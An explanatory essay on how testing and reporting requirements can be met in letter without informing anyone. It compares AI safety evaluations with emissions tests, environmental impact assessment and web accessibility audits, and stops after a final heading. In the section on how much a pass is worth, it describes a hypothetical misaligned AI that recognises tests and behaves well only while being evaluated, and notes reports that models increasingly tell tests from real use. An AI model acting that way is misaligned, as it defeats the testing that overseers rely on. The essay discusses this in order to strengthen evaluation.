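# How evaluation requirements get satisfied in letter but not spirit

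## What an evaluation requirement asks for and how it can be met without informing anyone

An evaluation requirement is a rule that obliges someone to test a system or report the results. It may appear in a statute, a code of practice, a contract or a company's public promise. In artificial intelligence, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen, or how often it complies with requests it should refuse.

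Such rules are becoming more common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are documents that set out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. Most of these efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of them law. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow rules they write themselves, while the EU Code of Practice was written to prevent superficial testing.

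Regulators and customers want test results because they cannot judge the system by looking at it. But a company can satisfy every word of an evaluation requirement and still tell them little they didn't already know, usually because the requirement left something for the company to decide.

### The parts of a requirement

A complete requirement settles seven things. Whatever the drafters leave open, the tested party decides, and it can decide in its own favour.

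| Part | What the tested party can do if the rule leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Define its product, or arrange its business, so that it falls outside the rule |
| Which risk or ability to test | Examine a mild risk and leave the serious one alone |
| Which test to use | Pick a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) that nearly any system passes, or put little work into elicitation (the tools, prompts, computing time and extra training that bring out a model's full ability) |
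| Which version to test | Score the best-behaved checkpoint (a saved version from one moment in training) and release another |
| When to test | Test before the last big change, or publish after the launch. Without a retest trigger (an event, such as an update, that makes fresh testing compulsory) one old result can serve for years |
| Who does the testing | Do it in-house, or hire an outside evaluator who hopes for next year's contract |
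| What to report | Publish an aggregate score, a single number that combines many items, groups or languages, and drop the breakdown |

Several of these choices appear together in California's reporting on driverless cars. Under the state's older rules, companies testing on public roads reported their mileage and their disengagements, roughly the occasions when the car stopped driving itself. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that companies could differ in their vehicles, routes and conditions, and that the reports left out simulation, private roads and some activity outside the state. A company that kept to wide, quiet streets could report a lower disengagement rate than a rival with a safer car and a harder route. The state's motor vehicle department never presented the figures as a ranking, but problems arise when readers use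 them to rank companies.

A long report can also contain little information. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A developer that reports eight safety scores may therefore be giving readers closer to three distinct measurements.

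### Breach, letter-only compliance and substantive compliance

A breach is a failure to do what the text of a requirement says, such as promising a test and never running it. Letter-only compliance means doing what the text requires while giving little of the information the rule is meant to produce. Substantive compliance means following the text and also giving that information. These definitions don't depend on motive, so a company that resents a rule but still publishes a thorough test complies in substance.

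Tax lawyers have long known the middle category. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, sorts taxpayers into those who pay willingly ("committed compliance"), those who grumble and pay ("capitulative compliance"), those who hide the money ("non-compliance"), and those who use lawyers to meet the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it ("creative compliance").

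Her clearest example comes from British company accounts in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts, and the law counted company B as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. So A would take half the shares, its bank would take the other half, and each would appoint half the directors. A's directors got twice as many votes as the bank's. A could win every vote while meeting neither part of the definition, and B's borrowing stayed out of A's accounts.

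McBarnet points out that the legality of creative compliance is "only a claim" until a court rules on it, and that the claim often succeeds because nobody contests it. McBarnet also notes that precise rules can work as recipes for avoidance, which complicates the table above. When the British government began charging national insurance on bonuses paid in anything traded on a recognised exchange, including company shares, financial firms switched to paying bonuses in fine wine. Drafters who fix all seven parts of a testing requirement in great detail take away the tested party's discretion, but they also give it a specification to design around.

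### Two ways to beat an emissions test

Car emissions are a useful comparison because carmakers committed a clear breach of the rules but also did much that was largely lawful.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the published driving pattern of the official American emissions test. The software ran the full emission controls during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US law prohibits such a "defeat device" (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 cars (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

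The largely lawful conduct involved a European test for a different gas, carbon dioxide. Until 2017, the official CO2 figure for a new car in the EU came from a laboratory test on a rolling road, which followed a routine called the New European Driving Cycle. The SAM High Level Group (2016), a panel of scientific advisers to the European Commission, found that the procedure did not precisely define such things as the battery's charge, the type of tyres and the presence of exterior mirrors. Much of the room for manipulation was in the "coast down", in which the tester lets a car roll from about 100 km/h to a standstill to measure its resistance. Specially prepared tyres and ultra-low-friction oil lower the measured resistance, which then sets the load for the laboratory run. Transport & Environment's campaign leaflet *Common ways carmakers manipulate tests for CO2 emissions and fuel economy*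 adds that carmakers could declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

SMMT (2014), the British motor trade association, replied to the campaigners that a government-appointed agency witnesses every test, that nobody may tamper with a car's components, and that testers check random cars from the production line against the laboratory result. The two sides disagree on some facts. For example, the campaigners' list includes disconnecting the alternator, while the association insists that the alternator belt must be intact. But even if the association is right on every point, its reply addresses whether carmakers cheat, not whether an honestly run test resembles driving. *From Laboratory to Road*, a series of studies by the International Council on Clean Transportation, treated these as separate questions. Its 2014 edition described carmakers as apparently using "permitted flexibilities"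 and disclaimed any wish to incriminate them.

A later edition of *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official emissions figures with on-road data from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions exceeded official ones by about 8% in 2001 and by 39% in 2017. Over those years the official average fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but the estimated average on the road fell by only 10%, so more than half of the official improvement appeared only in laboratory tests.

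The gap also grew faster after the EU set binding CO2 targets in 2009, as the SAM High Level Group noted. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The studies that Tietge and colleagues reviewed attribute most of the growth to optimising for the test and exploiting its loopholes, and the gap tended to jump when a carmaker brought out a new generation of a model. Some of the growth has other causes, such as more cars having air conditioning, which testers leave switched off. Tietge and colleagues also point out that a manufacturer that reports realistic values has to spend more to reach the same target than a competitor that doesn't. A company may therefore tune its cars to the test because its rivals do, without any wish to mislead.

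The stricter laboratory test that the EU phased in from 2017 narrowed the gap between cars' official and real-world CO2 emissions but did not close it. A 2018 EU regulation acknowledged that any workable test needs some tolerance, but called for a method to correct results for the use of that tolerance. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap under the old test peaked at about 37%, for cars registered in 2016. Under the new one, drivers' own fuel records show a gap of 11–12% for 2021 to 2023, and on-board fuel meters in about eight million cars show a gap that rose from 18% to 19%. Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official figure in 2023, mainly because the test procedure overestimates how much they are driven on electricity, so a carmaker can follow the procedure correctly and still publish a figure that is far too low.

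### How much a pass is worth

People can compare a carmaker's CO2 figure with fuel receipts, but there is no similar record for checking whether an AI model is safe. A reader of a test report can instead judge how informative a pass is by how much more likely a safe system is to pass than an unsafe one.

A regulator who thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe learns little when it passes a lenient test. If 99% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones pass, testing 100 of each produces 189 passes, 99 of them from safe systems, so a pass raises the regulator's confidence from 50% to 52%. With a discriminating test that 95% of safe systems and only 10% of unsafe ones pass, 95 of the 105 passes come from safe systems, so a pass raises confidence to 90%.

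The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (share of safe systems that pass ÷ share of unsafe systems that pass)

| | Lenient test | Discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 99% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 90% | 10% |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| Confidence in safety after a pass | 52% | 90% |
| Confidence in safety after a failure | 9% | 5% |

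Both developers can truthfully write "our model passed." Unless the report indicates how often an unsafe system would pass, the reader can't tell a ratio of 1.1 from one of 9.5. The table also shows why a developer with a safe model might prefer the lenient test, where the risk of an embarrassing false alarm is 1%, compared with 5% on the better test.

In principle, a developer could make up for weak tests by running many independent ones. About 24 independent passes at a ratio of 1.1 provide as much evidence as one pass at 9.5. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, so the later passes add much less than the first.

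Selective reporting can also make a good test less informative. Suppose a developer runs the discriminating test on five versions of its model and publishes only the best result. If the five attempts are independent, an unsafe developer's chance of having at least one pass to show rises from 10% to 41%, and a safe developer's chance rises to nearly 100%. The ratio between the safe and unsafe developers' chances drops from 9.5 to about 2.4, and a reader who knew about the other attempts would be 71% confident that the developer is safe, instead of 90%. The developer gained this advantage from the parts of the rule on versions and reporting, without any change to the test's items or scoring.

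There is also a limit to what a test of practical size can show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this limit the "evidential ceiling" and defines it as the most that one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given the number of trials the tester can run. For example, a system that gets through 300 independent trials without a failure may still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. In a product with millions of users, that rate would produce many failures.

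All of this assumes that a system behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows how much the evidence from testing depends on this assumption. Suppose a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, has a fixed 1% chance of misbehaving on any given input. If the odds of misalignment start out even, about a thousand tests without misbehaviour bring them below 1 in 20,000. But if the AI can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a misaligned AI passes as often as an aligned one, and a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. Volkswagen's software did this in American emissions tests. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this has made reliable testing before release harder.

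The percentages in the table are assumed, and for real AI tests nobody knows the pass rate of unsafe systems with much precision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes this difficulty in a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its overseers. The reviewers agreed that the strength of the evidence mattered more than the bare pass, and two of them tried to weigh it formally. They left the numbers out of their main text because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. It is therefore more useful to consider the ratio when reading a report than to require the report to give a figure for it.

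### Why a thin report rarely reveals a motive

Unlike McBarnet's taxpayers, who know what they are doing, some organisations arrive at empty compliance more or less sincerely. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) asked why discrimination persisted in American workplaces after virtually every company had adopted a policy against it. In her account, the law was broad and ambiguous, which left managers to work out what compliance looked like. They produced handbooks, procedures and training courses, many of them largely symbolic. Judges then began to accept the existence of a policy as a sign of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked. Edelman also attributes this symbolic compliance to the lack of clear outcome measures and the presence of legal intermediaries such as compliance professionals. AI testing plainly has ambiguous law and lacks clear outcome measures. Readers could come to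 treat the mere existence of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, as evidence, as judges did with anti-discrimination policies.

Outsiders also can't easily rule out three innocent explanations for a thin report, though a developer with something to hide would give the same ones. The first is that thorough testing is expensive. Severe failures are rare, and Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that cars differ in how often they have them. The second is that the science is immature. If DeepMind's reviewers could not settle on numbers, a developer that omits them may have none worth publishing. The third is that secrecy can be legitimate, since a full account of the weapon-making steps a model can help with would be useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

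Decades of emissions testing did not make manufacturers' motives much easier to judge. A German car magazine drove 600 cars economically over a fixed route and compared their fuel consumption with the official figures. Five makes could beat their official figures, by up to 11.4%, while seven others used 10% to 14.4% more. The SAM High Level Group did not take these differences as a measure of manufacturers' honesty, because the test cycle favoured small engines and certain technologies, and it found no scientific analysis of whether some makers exploited the leeway in the test more than others.

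Even at Volkswagen, the truth came out slowly. After a university team published road measurements of the company's cars in 2014, American regulators ran their own tests and asked the company increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical and technological problems.

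## Environmental impact assessment: split projects, narrow scope and promised mitigation

An environmental impact assessment is a study of the probable effects of a proposed project, such as a dam or a motorway, on its surroundings, which the authorities are supposed to have before they approve the project. The United States introduced the requirement in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970, and the European Community followed with a directive in 1985. Lawsuits since then have left a detailed record of how agencies and developers can follow the procedure without finding out or disclosing very much.

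### How the American and European procedures work

NEPA applies to federal agencies when they build, fund or license a project. An agency first checks whether the project belongs to a category that normally has no significant effects (a "categorical exclusion"). If it doesn't, staff may write a short study called an environmental assessment. This leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review, or to a full environmental impact statement. For a full statement, the agency compares the project with alternatives, publishes a draft for comment and publishes a final version before deciding.

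Few projects get a full environmental impact statement. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported a White House estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions, fewer than 5% were environmental assessments and fewer than 1% were full statements. In most cases, then, the choice of review type matters more than the quality of any statement.

NEPA also leaves an agency free to approve a harmful project. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service published a statement of almost 150 pages that discussed the likely harm to the valley's air and mule deer. The Court held unanimously that once the Forest Service had followed the procedure, it could have issued the permit even if the valley lost its entire deer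 herd, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, do limit the harm an agency may permit.

The EU directive also prescribes a procedure rather than an outcome. Projects on its first list, which includes motorways, always need an assessment. For projects on its second list, each member state decides which need one, either case by case or by setting thresholds. The developer supplies the information, including a description of the project, its main effects, the measures that would reduce them and a summary for non-specialists. Developers usually hire consultants to write this, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, later tested what happens when the inspected party picks and pays the inspector.

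### Splitting a project

A size threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Ireland's rules in the 1990s required an assessment for new forests of more than 70 hectares, peat extraction of more than 50 hectares and land reclamation of more than 100 hectares. To limit project splitting, the forestry rule counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, but it did not count adjacent land planted by other developers.

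The European Commission took Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). Ireland did not dispute that no peat extraction project had ever been assessed, although machines had turned small-scale cutting into an industry. At Clonfinane Bog, which the Irish authorities had identified as scientifically important, extraction began in 1994 on an area below the 50-hectare threshold. By the time anyone asked about an assessment, in 1996, the works had passed that threshold. In the Burren, a limestone landscape full of archaeological remains, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites, none of which had been assessed. They covered 256 hectares in total, an average of about four hectares each, against a threshold of 100.

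Ireland replied that the directive expressly allowed thresholds and that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused them. It pointed out that 256 hectares was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000. It also argued that an assessment would cost more than a small turf-cutter could earn, and that other laws already protected valuable bogs. The CJEU ruled that the Commission didn't need to show actual abuse, because the Irish rules were defective as written. A member state that looks only at size, and doesn't guard against splitting, can end up exempting a whole class of projects that together do serious harm. Ireland won on one point, because the Commission had failed to show that Irish sheep farming counted as a "project".

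A forester who planted 69 hectares had complied with the letter of Irish law, but Ireland had breached the directive by writing a rule that let whole classes of projects avoid the required assessment.

Project splitting looked more deliberate in Madrid, where the city council approved works in 2005 to rebuild almost all of the M-30 ring road and put parts of it underground. Regional rules required an environmental assessment for roadworks on a stretch of more than five kilometres. The council divided the scheme into 15 projects, only one of which was longer than that. By some estimates, the full scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%, although the council said it aimed to reduce congestion and accidents, not to add capacity.

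The council denied trying to avoid the directive. It said that every Spanish authority that had reviewed the works had read the law the same way, and that the directive did not mention urban roads. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the CJEU rejected the argument about urban roads and held that nobody may get round the directive by splitting a project. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* noted that the ruling made little difference to the M-30, which was almost complete.

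National courts have since applied the rule early enough to affect the outcome. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* describes a 2013 English case involving a biomass plant and a heat and power plant, about a kilometre apart, that were to be linked by a gas pipe. The Court of Appeal held that the council should have treated them as a single project.

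### Choosing the baseline and the alternatives

An assessment compares a project with what would happen without it, so a high estimate of what would happen anyway makes the project look less harmful. The planners of the Monroe Connector, a toll road near Charlotte, North Carolina, compared development with and without the road. But their figures for growth without the road came from a forecast that assumed it would be built, so both scenarios partly reflected the road's effects. When the public asked about this, the agencies gave incorrect information. In *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the agencies had violated NEPA, mainly by failing to disclose the assumption. The agencies redid the analysis, chose the same road, and opened it in 2018.

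An agency can also set a high baseline in good faith. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service predicted that, without countermeasures, traffic and wood smoke from private development would push the valley's air quality below state standards even if nobody built the resort. This prediction made the resort's own contribution look smaller, but it may well have been correct.

An agency can also define a project's purpose so narrowly that only one option achieves it. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers accepted the city's premise that both should draw on a single source, so it never studied using two smaller ones. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), another appeals court held that the Corps should have questioned the premise.

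Uncertain harms raise a similar problem of scope. Until 1986, an agency that could not obtain important information had to describe the worst case and say how probable it was. Critics complained that this gave too much weight to speculative harms. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, replaced the rule with one requiring agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the impacts by generally accepted methods. The new rule still covered remote but severe consequences, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson*.

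### Promising mitigation

Mitigation means steps that avoid, reduce or compensate for harm. An agency that expects a significant effect can add mitigation to the plan, conclude that the remaining effect is not significant, and skip the full environmental impact statement. Lawyers call this conclusion a mitigated finding of no significant impact. It is correct only if the mitigation works, and the mitigation usually takes place after the review has closed.

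In *O'Reilly v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2007), an appeals court rejected one of these findings, for a housing development on wetlands in Louisiana. The Corps had described the mitigation broadly, without explaining how it would make the harm less than significant.

Courts have asked less of full environmental impact statements. The Forest Service expected most of the harm from the proposed resort at Sandy Butte to come from houses and roads that the resort would attract to the valley, on land the agency did not control. It therefore listed measures that other authorities could take, such as limiting wood stoves and passing ordinances against free-roaming dogs. It called its proposals conceptual and promised more detail later. The magistrate who first heard the case found the list to be "more—not much more—but more than a mere listing". An appeals court wanted a developed plan before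 any permit was issued, reasoning that nobody could judge the effectiveness of measures that did not yet exist.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to evaluate the consequences fairly, but doesn't have to adopt a plan or obtain any assurance that third parties will act. This makes some sense, since otherwise a county could block a federal decision by doing nothing. But it also means that readers of the statement can't tell which measures will be carried out and which are only possibilities. Nobody found out whether the measures at Sandy Butte would have worked, because the developers abandoned the resort in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopaedia of Washington State history.

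The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that the mitigated finding may be one of NEPA's more useful products. A developer who wants to avoid the cost of a full statement has a reason to make the project less harmful. But as Karkkainen pointed out, agencies rarely check afterward, so they do not know how often this works. Federal rules that took effect in July 2024 required agencies that relied on mitigation to publish a plan for monitoring it, but the rules lasted less than a year.

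### Assessing after the decision

A study can be thorough and still come too late to influence the decision. In 1996 the US fisheries service signed an agreement to support the Makah tribe's request for a quota to hunt grey whales. It then wrote an environmental assessment, which found no significant impact. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court ruled that the agency broke the law by committing itself before it looked at the consequences.

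Irish law went further and let developers who had built without a required assessment apply for permission afterwards. The CJEU's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008) upheld the Commission's complaint about this. One of the projects in the case was a wind farm at Derrybrien, County Galway, where there was a large peat landslide during construction in 2003. Ireland still had not properly assessed the wind farm by 2019, when the CJEU fined the country €5 million, plus €15,000 for each further day of delay.

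An honest assessment can also become outdated when the facts change. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, the companion case to *Robertson*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if part of the project remains to be done and new information shows significant effects that the agency has not already considered. But the agency makes that judgement itself, and courts review it leniently. In *Marsh*, the Court let stand the Army Corps' decision that new information did not call for a supplement for a dam in Oregon.

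### How often the predictions came true

Researchers have occasionally gone back to completed projects to compare the predictions with what happened, but they had trouble finding predictions that could be checked. Bisset (1984), in *Post-development Audits to Investigate the Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions*, looked at four large British developments whose assessments contained 791 predictions. Only 77, about one in ten, were specific enough and had enough data behind them to audit. Bisset judged 57 of the 77 probably accurate.

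*The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (Culhane, 1987) examined 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements. Most of the forecasts contained no numbers. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third of the actual impacts were close to the forecast without some qualification. A forecast that an effect will be "minor" or "localised" is compatible with almost any outcome, so the low rate of clear errors is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

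Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, counted only numerical predictions that could be tested against monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% is a perfect prediction. Accuracy averaged 33% where the actual impact was worse than predicted, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. So errors went in both directions, but the largest tended to favour the developers.

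These audits are old, cover few projects, and can't include projects that nobody monitored. They are better evidence of how assessments are written than of how much harm the projects did. They also can't show that anyone made vague predictions on purpose. Ecological forecasting is difficult, so scientists may write "minor" instead of giving a number out of caution, while developers may do it to evade scrutiny.

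### Whether assessment improves projects anyway

Defenders of environmental assessment say that critics overlook the changes developers make before filing. A developer that expects scrutiny will drop the worst route or move a dam, and the published assessment will then describe a project that isn't very harmful. An assessment may therefore look like a formality even when the process has worked.

The best-known evidence comes from Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. To comply with NEPA, both agencies hired biologists and other environmental specialists, who argued for changes to projects from the inside. Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress in 1992 that assessment had kept the government from being pushed into the wrong technology for making tritium, which is used in nuclear weapons.

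Even Sandy Butte partly supports the defence. After the statement came out, the Forest Service, the Environmental Protection Agency, a state department and the county signed an agreement to take certain mitigating actions. The appeals court thought the agreement vague and doubted that anyone would carry it out, but without the assessment there might have been no agreement.

It is hard to say how common such improvements are, since nobody can observe the project a developer would have proposed without the law. In Taylor's account, the specialists had influence because outside critics could read their work and take the agency to court, which made it risky for colleagues to ignore them. If that is right, the informal benefits of assessment depend on how closely judges examine the document.

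### What American courts and regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

NEPA gives citizens no express right to sue over a poor environmental impact statement, but courts began hearing such cases in the early 1970s. Opponents of a project now usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The risk of a lawsuit gave agencies a reason to take assessment seriously, but also to write down everything a judge might later find missing. The Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged more than 600 pages. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation. The page limit excludes appendices, so an agency can meet it partly by moving material into them.

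One of the longest impact statements led to the most important recent ruling. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published a statement of more than 3,600 pages. The Board studied the railway's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air in detail. It also noted that the railway might lead to more oil drilling and refining, and forecast the number of wells, but did not fully analyse the effects of this activity. The Board said that it had no power over drilling or refining and that the effects were speculative. An appeals court found the analysis inadequate and cancelled the Board's approval of the railway.

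The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), although three justices did not join the majority's reasoning. The majority held that judges must give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers, how much detail it includes and where it draws the line on indirect effects. An agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even if its own decision makes that project more likely. A court that finds a statement deficient need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better statement.

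The ruling leaves American law on splitting much weaker than European law. The CJEU asks whether projects are likely to have significant effects together. An American judge must now accept an agency's reasonable decision to treat two neighbouring developments as separate projects, even if the judge would have treated them as one.

The majority defended this partly by arguing that strict review had failed to achieve its own aims. It said demanding judges had made cautious agencies write ever longer statements, while opponents used lawsuits to delay even wind and solar farms. The Uinta statement gives the argument some support, since its 3,600 pages had not satisfied the appeals court. But the majority's remedy leaves the agency to decide which findings are important, so it does not ensure that a shorter statement would include the ones readers need.

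Lawyers differ over how much the ruling changed the law. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the justices had clarified the existing standards, modified them or announced new ones. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, wrote that the modern era of environmental law had ended, at least for NEPA. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expected more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error.

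The government has withdrawn the common rules for how agencies carry out an assessment. An appeals court concluded in 2024 that the Council on Environmental Quality never had the authority to issue binding regulations, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to rescind them, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. The Council's interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), removed them all effective April 11, 2025, and the Council made the removal final, without changes, on January 8, 2026.

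NEPA itself is short, and the regulations had supplied much of what made a statement informative. In *Robertson*, the justices traced the duty to discuss mitigation partly to the Act but "more expressly" to the regulations. The regulations also required agencies to invite public comments on a draft, respond to serious opposing views and, more recently, monitor mitigation. Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An agency may keep all these duties or drop some of them, so it now has more say over what it must do to comply.

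In September 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed changing the law again with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would shorten reviews under NEPA and other environmental laws. Supporters say that long reviews delay power lines, mines and other infrastructure, while critics warn that shorter deadlines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). The Senate passed the bill on November 19. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176 (Williams, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*) and sent it to President Trump.

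## Accessibility compliance: self-declared conformance, automated scans and overlays

NEPA requires an agency to study a project but lets it approve the project whatever the study finds. Web accessibility law instead mostly requires a result, a website or app that disabled people can use, and lets the owner decide how to check.

Many blind people browse with a screen reader, software that reads a page's text and controls aloud. People who can't use a mouse often navigate with the keyboard. Whether a site works for them depends on code that other visitors never notice. Buyers and regulators can't judge accessibility by looking at the screen, so they often rely on the vendor's statement or an automated scan.

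### The standard and the vendor's own report

The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes. WCAG consists of "success criteria". One requires that people be able to operate a page with a keyboard alone, and another requires that an image have a text description ("alt text") conveying the same information. Each criterion has a level. Level A covers the most basic needs, most laws adopt level AA, and level AAA adds criteria that some content can't meet. A site that fails a single relevant criterion at level A or AA does not conform to level AA.

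Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make the technology they build, buy and use accessible. The standard for web content is level AA. An agency that wants to buy software normally asks the vendor for a conformance report. Vendors usually write it on the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The form lists the criteria, and the vendor chooses a conformance term for each and adds remarks.

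"Supports" means the product offers at least one way of meeting the criterion without known defects, and a vendor that has barely tested its product will know of few. "Does not support" means most of the product fails the criterion. "Partially supports" covers everything in between, so a vendor can use it whether one button in a thousand is unlabelled or four hundred are. WCAG has no such middle grade and would count "partially supports" as a failure.

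Under the form's instructions, the vendor is supposed to explain in the remarks which functions fail and how, and to state how it evaluated the product. A vendor can fill the remarks box with "some exceptions exist," but that is nearly worthless to a buyer compared with a specific remark, such as that keyboard users can't reach the calendar on the booking page.

The middle grade does help agencies compare products. Few complex products conform fully, and an agency that can't find one that does must buy the product that best meets the standards. Graded answers are more useful for that choice than a long list of failures. But someone has to check that the grades are true. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported from the government's latest review that nearly half of federal agencies do not verify that the technology they buy from contractors meets the standards.

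### What an automated scan misses

A scanner applies a list of rules to a page's code. It can detect that an image has no description, but it is much worse at detecting whether a description is right.

The UK Government Digital Service built a page full of deliberate accessibility faults to measure how much automated scanners miss. *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes the page's 143 barriers, in 19 categories, and the results from 10 tools. The best tool found 37% of the barriers, or 41% counting prompts for a human to check something. All ten tools missed the same 42 barriers, including long passages in italics and links distinguished from other text only by colour.

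The service later revised the page to 142 barriers and tested more tools. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, last updated in April 2018, gives these results:

| Tool | Found or flagged for a human to check | Found outright |
|---|---|---|
| FAE | 50% | 28% |
| Asqatasun | 47% | 25% |
| SortSite | 40% | 40% |
| WAVE | 39% | 30% |
| Siteimprove | 36% | 29% |
| AChecker | 35% | 31% |
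| ASLint | 35% | 28% |
| Tenon | 34% | 34% |
| HTML_CodeSniffer | 34% | 20% |
| aXe | 30% | 29% |
| Google ADT | 17% | 17% |
| EIII | 17% | 17% |
| Nu Html Checker | 16% | 13% |

The exact shares depend heavily on which faults the testers plant. Steve Green, a reader who commented on the 2017 results, thought they made the tools look better than they are, because the page had no date pickers, carousels or custom form controls, which cause many of the serious failures he encounters. Another reader, Wilco Fiers, who helped lead a World Wide Web Consortium group on testing rules, objected that nobody designs scanners for such an unrealistic page. *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* reports a 2023 test by the consultancy Equal Entry, in which six scanners found between 4 and 11 of the 104 faults planted in a reference site.

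Scanners also raise false alarms. Fiers described a trade-off in which a tool that reports only near-certain faults overlooks more of the real ones. An academic benchmark of six tools against an earlier version of WCAG found some evidence of this. The tools covered at most half of the success criteria and caught 14% to 38% of violations, and about a third of the faults reported by some of the more thorough tools were false. In Equal Entry's test, though, the most thorough scanner found 11 real faults and raised only 2 false alarms, while another found 4 and raised 474.

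Tool makers dispute some of this research. In *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, Groves criticised the academic benchmark and complained that researchers often use outdated tools, or tools that can't inspect a page after the browser has assembled it. That is a fair objection to old figures, but the British and Equal Entry tests also found that scanners missed most of the planted faults.

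Scan results also depend on the tool. Pool (2023), in *Accessibility Metatesting*, ran nine tools on 121 web pages of interest to the American company CVS Health, and each tool found numerous faults that the other eight missed. A second scanner therefore adds information, unlike many of the overlapping AI safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed. But if a contract asks for a clean scan without naming the tool, the vendor can look for one that doesn't detect the faults in its product.

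### A perfect score on an unusable page

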